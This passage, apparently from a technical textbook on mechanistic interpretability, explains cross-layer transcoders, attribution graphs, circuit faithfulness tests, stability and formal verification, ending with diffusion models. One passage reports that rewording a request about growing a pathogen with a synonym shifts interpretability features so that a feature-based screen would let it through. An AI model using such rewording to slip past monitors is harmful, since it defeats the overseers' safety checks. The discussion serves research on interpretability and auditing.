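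In a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $a_k$ holds the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the predicted MLP output at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat y_\ell = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{dec}^{k \to \ell}\, a_k.$$

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) shortens the circuits, because networks often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) traced the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with a separate transcoder for each layer and found a path of seven features that all stood for Copenhagen. The CLT replaced this path with features in the first layer.

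Training a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) takes a lot of computation. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with two million features for Gemma 2 2B, a model with two billion parameters, would take about 210 hours on an H100 graphics processor. For the nine-billion-parameter version and a CLT with five million features, they estimate 3,844 hours.

### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph describes how a model arrived at one output token on one prompt. The method of Ameisen and colleagues has these steps:

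1. Run the original model on the prompt, and save its attention patterns and the scaling factors of its normalisation layers.
2. Replace the MLP layers with the CLT, and hold the attention patterns and scaling factors at their saved values.
3. At each layer and token position, add the difference between the true MLP output and the CLT's prediction. This error term is a constant.
4. Compute the edges between input tokens, active features, error terms and outputs.
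5. Prune the graph.
6. Label the remaining features and group those with similar roles.
7. Test the resulting account by changing features in the original model.

The error terms are necessary because the CLT is not accurate enough on its own. Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model on tokens that the model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. When the CLT replaced the MLP layers, the most likely token stayed the same only half the time. With the error terms and frozen attention, the replacement reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly on the chosen prompt. The error terms have no label and no incoming edges, so any path traced back to one ends there.

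Freezing attention and normalisation makes the remaining calculation linear, apart from the threshold that decides whether a feature is active. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is an effective weight that adds up all the direct routes from one to the other, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. One backward pass from a target gives all its incoming edges.

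Suppose a "Texas" feature has three incoming edges. A "Dallas" feature with activation 4 and weight 0.5 contributes 2.0, a "state" feature with activation 2 and weight 0.25 contributes 0.5, and an error term contributes 0.3. The total is 2.8, so if the threshold is 1, "Texas" is active with that value. Halving the activation of "Dallas" should lower the activation of "Texas" to 1.8.

A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. To find the important parts, the pruning step takes the absolute values of each node's incoming edges and rescales them to add up to 1. It then multiplies these shares along each path from a node to the output and adds the products to get the node's influence. In the example, "Dallas" accounts for 2.0 / 2.8 = 0.71 of the input to "Texas". If "Texas" accounts for 0.6 of the input to the output "Austin", the influence of "Dallas" along this path is 0.6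 × 0.71 = 0.43. The step then adds nodes to the pruned graph, from most to least influential, until they account for a chosen share of the total influence.

The table shows the result for a prompt that asks for an acronym. Completeness measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from parts of the graph we can still see, rather than from error terms or pruned nodes.

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
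|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.90 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.80 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | 27 | 0.58 |

Researchers group the features by hand. In another acronym prompt, three features responded to the word "digital" in different spellings and contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues grouped the three into what they call a supernode. They tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed.

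### The capital of the state containing Dallas

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a CLT with 30 million features. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

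The graph contained both routes. "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, while features for the word "capital" activated a group of features that promote the names of capitals. The two paths met in features that promote "Austin". Direct edges also connected "Dallas" to "Austin", bypassing Texas.

To test the longer route, Lindsey and colleagues changed the features in the original model. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and the features that promote "Austin", but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named the capitals of other states. Inhibiting "capital" weakened the capital group and left "Texas" mostly unchanged. When they inhibited the capital group, the model no longer answered with a capital.

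They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the inhibition results, because disrupting a network can change its answer for many reasons, but few of them would make it name the capital of the new state. Swapping in places that aren't US states also worked in some cases, but needed stronger interventions.

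Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases come from that quarter, and even they explain only a small part of what the model computes. The Dallas example therefore shows that the model can use an intermediate step, but not how often it does.

### An open library

Hanna and colleagues built circuit-tracer so that other researchers could use the method on open models. It computes the graph, prunes it, displays it for labelling and runs the interventions. It doesn't train transcoders, but they provide ready-made ones for several models. Because transcoders are often much larger than the model itself, the library keeps part of them on disk and loads it only when required. This let the team trace models with up to 14 billion parameters, compared with two billion in earlier open-source work. The library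 can trace Gemma 2 2B on a graphics processor with 15 GB of memory. The website Neuronpedia offers the same analysis without programming.

Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 2 2B and again found "Texas" features between "Dallas" and "Austin". They multiplied these features' activations by −4 and set the "California" features to ten times their activation on the Oakland prompt. The probability of "Austin" fell from 0.44 to 0.09, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer, with a probability of 0.30. This shift required activations far outside the features' usual range, so the experiment doesn't measure how much each feature contributes in normal use.

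Each graph covers a single prompt. Hanna and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to combine many graphs into one mechanism for a task. This is hard partly because a CLT can split a general feature into many narrow ones. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

### What frozen attention hides

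*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides an attention head into two units. The QK unit, made from the query and key matrices, determines where the head attends. The OV unit, made from the value and output matrices, determines what it copies from there. Attribution graphs include the OV unit, but they freeze the attention pattern, so they can't explain the QK unit.

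For some prompts, this removes the most interesting part. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", an induction head finds the word that followed the first "Aunt" and predicts "Sally". The attribution graph only has edges from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so it doesn't show that the repeated "Aunt" mattered. Ameisen and colleagues had a similar result with a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The graph traced the answer "B" back to the letter B in the prompt but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year.

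The same approach can be extended to attention, because a head's score for a pair of positions splits into contributions from pairs of features. If the residual stream at the current position is $\sum_p a_p f_p$ and at an earlier one is $\sum_q b_q g_q$, then, up to a scaling factor, the score is

$$\sum_{p,q} a_p\, b_q\; f_p^\top W_{QK}\, g_q.$$

In the Aunt Sally example, the pair "this token is Aunt" and "the previous token was Aunt" should have a large term. But with a hundred active features at each position, each head has 10,000 terms for every pair of positions. The terms also explain only the score. The softmax compares that score with the scores of all other positions, so a head may attend to "Sally" partly because other positions scored low.

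Hanna and colleagues point to work by Kamath and colleagues (2025) that adds SAEs for the attention layers or the residual stream to address this gap. A 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues also lists a different approach, training models with sparse attention from the start.

Graphs also leave out inactive features, although their inactivity can matter. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features meaning roughly "can't answer" are on by default, and features for well-known people switch them off. An explanation of why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan has to include the fact that the "can't answer" features would otherwise have been active. Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing the prompt with one about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

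### Whether the replacement works like the original

A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) learns to reproduce the outputs of the MLP layers, but it might do so by a different mechanism. Error terms guarantee that the replacement model agrees exactly with the original on the chosen prompt, so this agreement is no evidence that the mechanisms match. For example, suppose the original computes $ab$ and the replacement computes $(a + b)/2$. If $a$ and $b$ are both 1, both models give 1 and the error term is 0. If we then set $a$ to 0, the original gives 0 and the replacement gives 0.5.

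Interventions are a better test, because they change features in the original model and check whether the graph predicted the effect. In one experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The graph had one path that estimated the sum as roughly 92 and another that used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that it ends in 5. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit path weakened while the rough estimate survived. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. But when they suppressed the features for the final 9, it answered 91, although 6 and 6 would give a final digit of 2. The graph predicted which path would weaken, but didn't fully account for the new answer.

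Larger tests gave similarly mixed results. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues ablated every feature in the graph and measured the effect on later features in the original model. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence the graph assigned. The researchers also made the same changes in the original and replacement models. One layer later, the two models' responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The differences grew considerably over the following layers.

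Some of the agreement is also built into the method. In the usual intervention, researchers fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers and let only the later layers recompute. Within that range, the direct effects of one feature on another have to match the graph, so the intervention tests only the graph's predictions for the later features and the output. Researchers also tend to change whole groups of features at once and report the layer range with the largest effect. The interventions therefore support the broad outline of a graph much better than its individual edges.

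Sometimes a graph contains too little to test. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling, and it refused. They couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms.

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, raise a related objection. They rephrased sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The table gives the overlap, which is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either list, averaged over layers. If two lists of 20 share 10 features, the overlap is 10 / 30 = 0.33.

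| Model | One synonym | Synonyms throughout | Sentence rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

In one example, replacing one word with a synonym changed the main features of a sentence about growing a pathogen to features about workplace culture. Someone using these features to screen requests would have let the reworded sentence through.

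The model may process the two sentences differently, so the low overlap doesn't prove that the features misrepresent it. Ladner and Althoff acknowledge this, and report that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-token prediction 21% of the time. To test the replacement layer more directly, they used formal verification to bound the largest gap between it and the original layer over a whole region of inputs. In GPT-2, the gap grew in the later layers. Retraining one SAE with this bound as part of the objective made the bound about 90% smaller, but only two or three of the top 20 features were then guaranteed to remain after rephrasing. These tests treat each layer separately and omit the error terms of an attribution graph, but they suggest that a graph for one sentence may not apply to a paraphrase.

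### Training a transformer to be readable

Training a network whose own parts are easier to understand avoids the need for a replacement model. In 2025, researchers at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping the model able to do the task. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those they found in ordinary transformers that predicted text equally well.

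One of these circuits closes a string in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another distinguishes single marks from double ones. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark, then copies that mark's type to the end of the string. The edges of this circuit are the network's own weights, so the circuit describes the network's computation directly.

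At a given size, a transformer with fewer non-zero weights predicts text less well. Larger models improve this trade-off between sparsity and capability, but the OpenAI team had difficulty keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also estimated that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability. Researchers still have to rely on replacement models to study models already in use, such as Claude 3.5 Haiku. The OpenAI team has made early attempts to link a sparse model's activations to those of an existing dense model.

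## Testing whether a found circuit is right

To support a circuit of attention heads, edges or learned features, researchers usually report a faithfulness score, the share of the behaviour that remains after they ablate everything else. A high score is weak evidence on its own because the circuit may still lack parts the network relies on, contain parts that do nothing, or be one of many that would score equally well.

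### Completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also judged their indirect object circuit by its completeness and minimality. Here $M$ is the set of all parts of the model, $C$ is the set of parts in the circuit, and $F(X)$ is the average logit difference when only the parts in $X$ are intact.

A circuit is complete if damage affects it in the same way as it affects the full model. For every set $K$ of parts of the circuit, this difference should be small:

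$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|.$$

A circuit is minimal if each of its parts matters in at least one situation. For every part $v$, there should be some set $K$ of the circuit's other parts that makes this difference large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|.$$

Suppose a model's output is max(a, b), where a and b are both 1 normally and 0 when ablated. A third component, c, has no effect on the output. The circuit {a, c} outputs 1, the same as the full model, so its faithfulness is 100%. But if we ablate a in both the circuit and the model, the circuit's output falls to 0 while the model's stays at 1 because of b, so the circuit is not complete. It is not minimal either, because removing c never changes the output.

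The circuit {a, b} meets both criteria. Removing a alone doesn't change the circuit's output, but removing a after b lowers the output from 1 to 0, so a counts as necessary. The definition allows other components to be removed first so that backup heads can belong to a minimal circuit.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million possible sets $K$, so researchers can only test some of them. A circuit can do well on random sets and still fail on a set chosen to expose a missing part.

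### Hypothesis tests

These definitions don't specify how small or large a difference has to be. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) replaced them with statistical tests. Each test starts from a default claim, called the null hypothesis, and rejects it if the data would be too unlikely were the claim true.

| Test | Null hypothesis | Conclusion if the test rejects it |
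|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit outscores the full model on 40–60% of inputs | The circuit and the model perform differently |
| Independence | Once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores are statistically independent of the full model's | Information about the task remains outside the circuit |
| Minimality | More than 90% of the time, removing a given edge changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge does | The edge is unnecessary |

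To get irrelevant edges for the minimality test, Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit and then removed one of the new edges. They repeated this 1,000 or 10,000 times, depending on the circuit. Testing many edges makes false positives more likely, so they divided the significance level of 0.05 by the number of edges tested.

The tests covered six circuits. Two belonged to transformers whose weights encode a known program, and both met the criteria. Researchers had found the other four in trained transformers. In toy transformers, the induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, while the docstring circuit, which predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation, passed only the minimality test. The two circuits from GPT-2 small, for identifying indirect objects and for the greater-than task, passed none of the three tests.

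The equivalence test measures how often the circuit outscores the model, but not by how much. A circuit whose logit difference is always 0.01 too low fails, while one whose logit difference is 5 too high on half the inputs and 5 too low on the other half passes. A circuit can also pass because there was too little data. The test wouldn't reject equivalence if the circuit outscored the model on 7 of 10 inputs, but it would for 700 of 1,000. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't study how often their tests miss a real difference.

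They also ran an easier test, comparing each circuit with 100 random circuits. The indirect object and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. This shows that the published circuits are far from arbitrary, though a random circuit of that size will usually lack a few essential edges.

Removing the circuit was a less informative test. Removing it did more damage than removing an equally large random circuit from the rest of the model, as expected. But on the two GPT-2 tasks, replacing the circuit's values with corrupted ones did more damage than corrupting the entire model. This could, for example, happen if the circuit contributes 3 to the logit difference and everything else contributes −1. Corrupting only the circuit would then change the total from 2 to −1, while corrupting everything would change it to 0. The effect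 disappeared when Shi and colleagues set the values to zero instead of corrupting them.

Shi and colleagues used the minimality results to remove about half of the edges from the greater-than circuit, and about a fifth from the indirect object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. They could also remove a few edges from the docstring circuit, although it had passed the minimality test. The irrelevant edges in that small model had almost no effect, so an edge needed only a tiny effect to count as necessary.

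### How the result depends on the method and the data

A circuit's score depends partly on how researchers measure it. When Miller and colleagues tested the indirect object circuit, some types of ablation pushed its faithfulness below 0%, and using more prompts to compute the average activations raised the score. They found similar variation for the docstring circuit and for a circuit for recalling which sport an athlete plays.

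Restoring a circuit in a corrupted run is the weaker of the two directions for this test, because the signal can also travel through parts outside the circuit, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

Even with a fixed method, the circuit can change with the data. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied how much the circuits that EAP-IG finds vary in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one test, the bootstrap, they drew 100 new datasets from the original prompts with replacement, so that some prompts occurred several times in a dataset and others not at all. They repeated the search on each dataset and measured the overlap between every two circuits as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one.

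| Change in the data | Average overlap | Prompts on which the circuit and the model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits with 100 edges each and an overlap of 0.561 share 72 edges. Resampling the same prompts changed the circuits more than rewriting them did. One likely reason is that a bootstrap dataset leaves out about 37% of the original prompts. The rows also cover different tasks, since Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the subject-verb agreement prompts.

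Some of the variation comes from the network itself. Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts and found that the standard deviation was often about half the mean. For effects estimated with EAP, it was often larger than the mean. Because only the top edges are kept, small differences in their average effects can change the circuit. Suppose two edges have true average effects of 0.50 and 0.49, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. In a sample of 100 prompts, the weaker edge will rank higher about 39% of the time. If the cutoff falls between them, the circuit depends on which prompts are in the sample.

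The circuit found also depends on the method's settings. On the greater-than task, Méloux and colleagues used one of seven configurations for the instruction-tuned Llama model as a reference. Replacing average activations with activations from a corrupted prompt reduced the overlap with the reference circuit to 0.571. When they also combined the scores with a median instead of a sum, the overlap fell to 0.086.

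These figures may somewhat understate how well EAP-IG does on well-chosen circuits. The Llama circuits for indirect objects had only 3 to 12 edges and disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so a faithfulness check would already have ruled them out. In circuits this small, a difference of one or two edges also changes the overlap a lot. The measure counts all edges equally, so circuits that share their most important edges but differ in minor ones could still have a low overlap.

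Méloux and colleagues provisionally suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. Two circuits of 100 edges each would need to share about 89 edges on average. The threshold is arbitrary, but anyone who publishes a circuit can run this test without new data.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A larger sample reduces random variation, but several circuits might explain a behaviour equally well even with unlimited data. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough that they could list every circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tested each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits got every answer right.

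They then tried to interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates, and found 45,543 valid interpretations in total, an average of about 536 per circuit. A single neuron can have several interpretations. Suppose it adds two binary inputs, so that its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron is an OR gate if we count activations above 0.5 as "true", and an AND gate if we count only those above 1.5.

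Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit didn't solve the problem. In this approach, researchers look for neurons that carry the algorithm's intermediate values. To test a match, they change an intermediate value to what it would be on another input, make the corresponding change to the neurons, and check that the algorithm and the network still agree. Méloux and colleagues found 159 perfect matches in the same network for just two algorithms that compute XOR.

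As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. The team also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. The whole network must have at least as many if the earlier layers contain at least one.

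These counts overstate the problem for someone judging a real circuit. Any circuit that gave the right answers was counted as valid, so adding an idle neuron to a valid circuit produces another. Some of the alternatives may also be parts of a single mechanism. In the max(a, b) example, {a} and {b} each reproduce the output, but the complete circuit contains both.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies, including that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it helps us predict and control the model. This is reasonable for a specific purpose, but circuits that give the same results on all the tests so far can lead to different predictions about the next one. For example, someone who thinks the circuit is {a} will expect ablating a to destroy the behaviour, but it won't.

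Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation. In their experiments this left more than one candidate, and they doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject an entirely different explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify leaving any component out, or in combining many kinds of evidence. They also consider that a unique explanation may be unattainable. Classical mechanics, for example, has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world differently but make the same predictions.

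The results might not carry over to language models, which have to use the same components for many tasks. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why. Until someone does, it's safer to call a result "a circuit" for the behaviour than "the circuit".

### Networks with a known circuit

We can test a search method directly on a network whose circuit we already know. Tracr produces such networks by compiling a program into a transformer's weights, as with the two compiled circuits above. But compiled weights are very different from trained ones, so a method that works on them may not work on a language model.

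The InterpBench benchmark (Gupta et al., 2024) uses semi-synthetic transformers as a compromise. Each is trained by gradient descent so that chosen components carry the intermediate values of a known program and the other components don't affect the output. The weights are more realistic and the right circuit is still known, but this training probably also removes the redundancy that makes circuits in ordinary models hard to find.

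A search method should also use the same type of ablation as its answer key, because even a known circuit depends on the type of ablation used, as the compiled transformer for "x" characters showed.

A good result on such a benchmark shows that a method can find circuits of a certain kind, but a particular circuit it finds in GPT-2 small still needs its own tests.

### Guarantees over a range of inputs

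A circuit can match the model on every test input and differ from it on inputs in between. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use neural network verification to rule this out over a continuous range of inputs. Let $f_G$ be the network and $f_C$ the circuit, with everything outside the circuit held at constant values. The circuit is input-robust if

$$\|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta$$

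for every input $z$ within a chosen distance of the examples. To prove this, the method runs the network and a copy of the circuit side by side on the same input, and a verification program computes a bound on the difference between their outputs.

For example, suppose the network computes a + 0.2b, with b between −1 and 1, and the circuit keeps a but fixes b at 0. Their outputs would differ by at most 0.06 in tests at b = 0.1 and b = 0.3, but can differ by as much as 0.2 over the full range of b. Verification would therefore certify the circuit for a tolerance of 0.25 but not for 0.1.

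A second guarantee, patching robustness, is that the circuit stays faithful when its input is fixed and the values outside it vary over everything that inputs in the chosen range could produce. This addresses the worry that a circuit is faithful only because of the particular values used to ablate the rest of the model.

Hadad and colleagues report that even infinitesimal changes to the input could break circuits found by sampling-based methods, while their own circuits kept the guarantee. The method has so far worked only on small image networks, for handwritten digits, small photographs and traffic signs. It is also harder to interpret for text, because the range around a token's embedding contains vectors that don't correspond to any token.

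### Four grades of minimality

Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality for faithful circuits. In their example, a network with inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$ combines six parts by XOR:

$$v_1 = x_2, \quad v_2 = v_3 = x_1, \quad v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \quad v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0.$$

The repeated parts cancel, so the output is $x_2$. A faithful circuit has to give this output for every input.

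| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of the parts breaks the circuit | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of parts breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | $v_1$ |

The circuit with $v_1, v_2, v_3$ is only locally minimal, because removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together leaves a faithful circuit. The last two circuits in the table are exact for every input but share no parts, so proving a circuit faithful doesn't show that it is the only faithful one.

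Every locally minimal circuit is also subset-minimal if adding parts never makes a faithful circuit unfaithful. That condition fails here, because adding $v_2$ to $v_1$ makes the circuit unfaithful. In a language model, attention heads that make the right answer less likely could have the same effect.

These grades differ from minimality as Wang and colleagues define it. For max(a, b), the circuit {a, b} is minimal in their sense but isn't even locally minimal, because either a or b alone is faithful. Searching for the smallest circuit is therefore a poor way to find a complete one.

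### Guarantees against changes in the dataset

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, address the instability of circuits between datasets. Their method works with any search algorithm:

1. Make 1,000 copies of the dataset, deleting each example from each copy with probability $p$.
2. Run the search on every copy.
3. Keep a component if its probability of being selected exceeds a threshold $\tau$, and reject it if its probability of being left out exceeds $\tau$. Otherwise, abstain, which also leaves the component out of the final circuit.

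Their theorem states that, with 99.9% confidence, every decision to keep or reject a component survives any $r$ insertions, deletions or substitutions of examples, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor.$$

With the default values for image networks, $p$ = 0.6 and $\tau$ = 0.95, $r$ is 1. Raising $r$ to 5 with the same threshold requires deleting about 89% of the examples from each copy, so the search then needs a large dataset to work at all.

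The formula guarantees less than the theorem's wording suggests. Suppose a search selects an edge whenever its dataset contains at least one of six particular prompts. With $p$ = 0.6, the selection probability is 1 − 0.6⁶ = 0.953, so the method keeps the edge. Deleting one of these prompts lowers the probability to 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922, and the method now abstains, even though $r$ is 1. The formula guarantees only that a majority of the runs would still select the edge.

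In tests on GPT-2 small, Anani and colleagues' circuits matched the perfect accuracy of EAP-IG circuits on three tasks with 38–75% fewer edges. The certified circuit for indirect objects still kept 12.9% of the model's edges, about four times as many as the published circuit. Because the software reuses computations between runs, the whole procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as a single search. Unlike verification, the procedure also works on larger networks, because it doesn't have to analyse the network itself.

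The image results are harder to interpret. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, certified circuits were 95% accurate, compared with 83% for ordinary circuits and 78% for the full network. On a set of unusually difficult photographs, they were 94% accurate, compared with 7% for the full network. Anani and colleagues take this as evidence that the circuits capture the concept better. But they tested each circuit only on images of its own class, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100% on crocodiles. Also, a circuit that succeeds where the network fails does not describe the network faithfully.

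Stability doesn't make a circuit correct. A search that returned the same ten edges for every dataset would pass any stability test.

### What the formal limits rule out

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff assume that researchers read a model's mechanism off the features of a replacement network, such as a sparse autoencoder or a transcoder. This assumption doesn't apply to circuits made of the model's own heads and edges, so the paper doesn't prove that mechanistic interpretability is impossible, despite its title.

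They also require the replacement to match the original for every similar sentence, because a safety auditor can't rely on labels that stop being accurate when someone rewords a request. This is reasonable for auditing, but a claim about one prompt doesn't need it. Their input sets also contain mixtures of the activations for different wordings, which might not occur for any actual sentence.

Their remaining premise is that the gap between the original and the replacement grows in GPT-2's later layers. Cautious bounds don't fully explain this growth, since the errors they found with specific inputs also grew. But the conclusion holds only for the replacements they tested, which retraining can improve. They hope to verify a whole model by proving that each block's possible outputs lie within the range they verified for the next block. In their GPT-2 test, the verified ranges were still about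 five times too small at one layer. Even a complete proof wouldn't show that the replacement has a feature for every dangerous concept.

Checking that a circuit matches a network on every possible input is computationally hard in general, even though checking it on a list of prompts is easy. Any logical formula can be turned into a network that outputs 1 when its input makes the formula true and 0 otherwise. A circuit that always outputs 0 matches this network on every input only if no input makes the formula true. A fast method for checking arbitrary circuits could therefore decide whether any given formula can be made true, and no fast method is known for that problem.

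Finding the smallest circuit is hard even for a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a network outputs 1 if any of its components is active, and we want a circuit that outputs 1 on six prompts. Component A is active on prompts 1, 2 and 3, B on 4, 5 and 6, and C on 1, 2, 4 and 5. The smallest circuit is {A, B}. A search that starts with the component active on the most prompts picks C, then has to add A for prompt 3 and B for prompt 6. In general, this is the set cover problem, which is NP-hard.

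These arguments apply to methods that must work on every network. They don't rule out fast methods for the networks that training produces, for finding a small circuit that may not be the smallest, or for testing a circuit on a sample of inputs.

Weaker guarantees can take far fewer tests. Hadad and colleagues describe a binary search, originally from Adolfi and colleagues, that finds a quasi-minimal circuit. It puts the parts in order and looks for a point where adding one more part makes the circuit faithful. For the 32,000 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests of faithfulness. Trying to remove every edge once takes 32,000 tests, and guaranteeing local minimality can take on the order of a billion.

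### A checklist for judging a circuit

Most of these tests need only more runs of the network or the search. Verification is practical only for small networks.

| Possible failure | Test that can reveal it |
|---|---|
| The circuit doesn't reproduce the behaviour | Corrupt everything outside it, and check the result for each prompt as well as on average |
| The score depends on the type of ablation | Repeat the test with averages and with values from other prompts |
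| The circuit lacks a backup or another important part | Remove the same parts from the circuit and the full model, and compare the outputs |
| It contains idle parts | Compare the effect of removing each edge with that of removing irrelevant edges |
| A random circuit would do as well | Measure the faithfulness of random circuits of the same size and larger |
| Gradients gave the wrong scores | Patch the chosen components exactly, along with some that the search rejected, starting with those that the ratio of Zhang and Wang flags |
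| The circuit depends on the sample of prompts | Repeat the search on 100 bootstrap datasets and report the overlap |
| It depends on the search settings | Repeat the search with other settings and report every circuit |
| A different circuit explains the behaviour equally well | Search again without allowing the parts of the first circuit |
| The search method misses circuits of this kind | Run it on a network with a known circuit, using the same type of ablation |
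| The account of what the parts do is wrong | Predict the result of a new intervention before running it |
| The circuit fails on inputs between the test examples | Verify it over a continuous range, if the network is small enough |

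## Circuits in diffusion models and variational autoencoders

The circuits described so far explain how a language model picks its next token, so a search can compare two logits after a single run of the network. An image diffusion model turns random noise into a whole picture by running the same network dozens of times. Researchers therefore have to decide again what to measure, which inputs to compare and when to intervene.

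### What to measure, compare and patch

Suppose we want to find the components that make a door red. The model has no logit for "red door", and comparing pixels doesn't help much, because moving the door slightly changes many pixels but not its colour. A common solution is to ask a vision-language model whether the door in the finished picture is red. This is good enough for judging an intervention, but gradient methods such as EAP also need a measure they can differentiate, and gradients can become unstable when traced from the finished picture back through many denoising steps.

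Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, avoid this problem by training a language model to answer questions about the final image from the diffusion model's activations $H$ at a single step. Their output measure is

$$M = \log P(\text{red} \mid H) - \log P(\text{blue} \mid H),$$

where the probabilities are those that the trained reader gives to the two answers. If it gives "red" a probability of 0.8 and "blue" 0.1, $M$ is about 2.08. This is the counterpart of the logit difference, but it depends on how well the reader understands the activations.

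The paired prompts might be "red door" and "blue door". Both runs must start from the same noise, or the pictures could differ in layout as well as colour. In a masked diffusion language model, both runs need the same masks. One should still average the results over several starting points, because a component may matter for one noise pattern but not another.

The same component also runs at every step, so a model with 1,375 components and 28 steps has 38,500 places to patch. Patching the right component may do nothing if the door's colour is already settled, or if later steps restore it. Many image models also run the network twice per step, once with the prompt and once without, so one has to choose which run to patch. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) describes this technique, which is called classifier-free guidance.

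Sammani, Deligiannis and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, measured when different properties of an image become fixed during generation. They started with a prompt such as "a realistic photo of a person", switched to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, and asked a vision-language model whether the finished picture showed an old person. They replaced any starting noise that would have produced the property without the switch. Across five models and about 800 descriptions, weather, season, colour and unusual combinations, such as a horse in a living room, had to be added to the prompt early, while age and gender could still be added around the middle. The experiment shows that an intervention at a late step can miss a component that mattered earlier, though it doesn't locate any component.

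### Language models retrained to fill in masks

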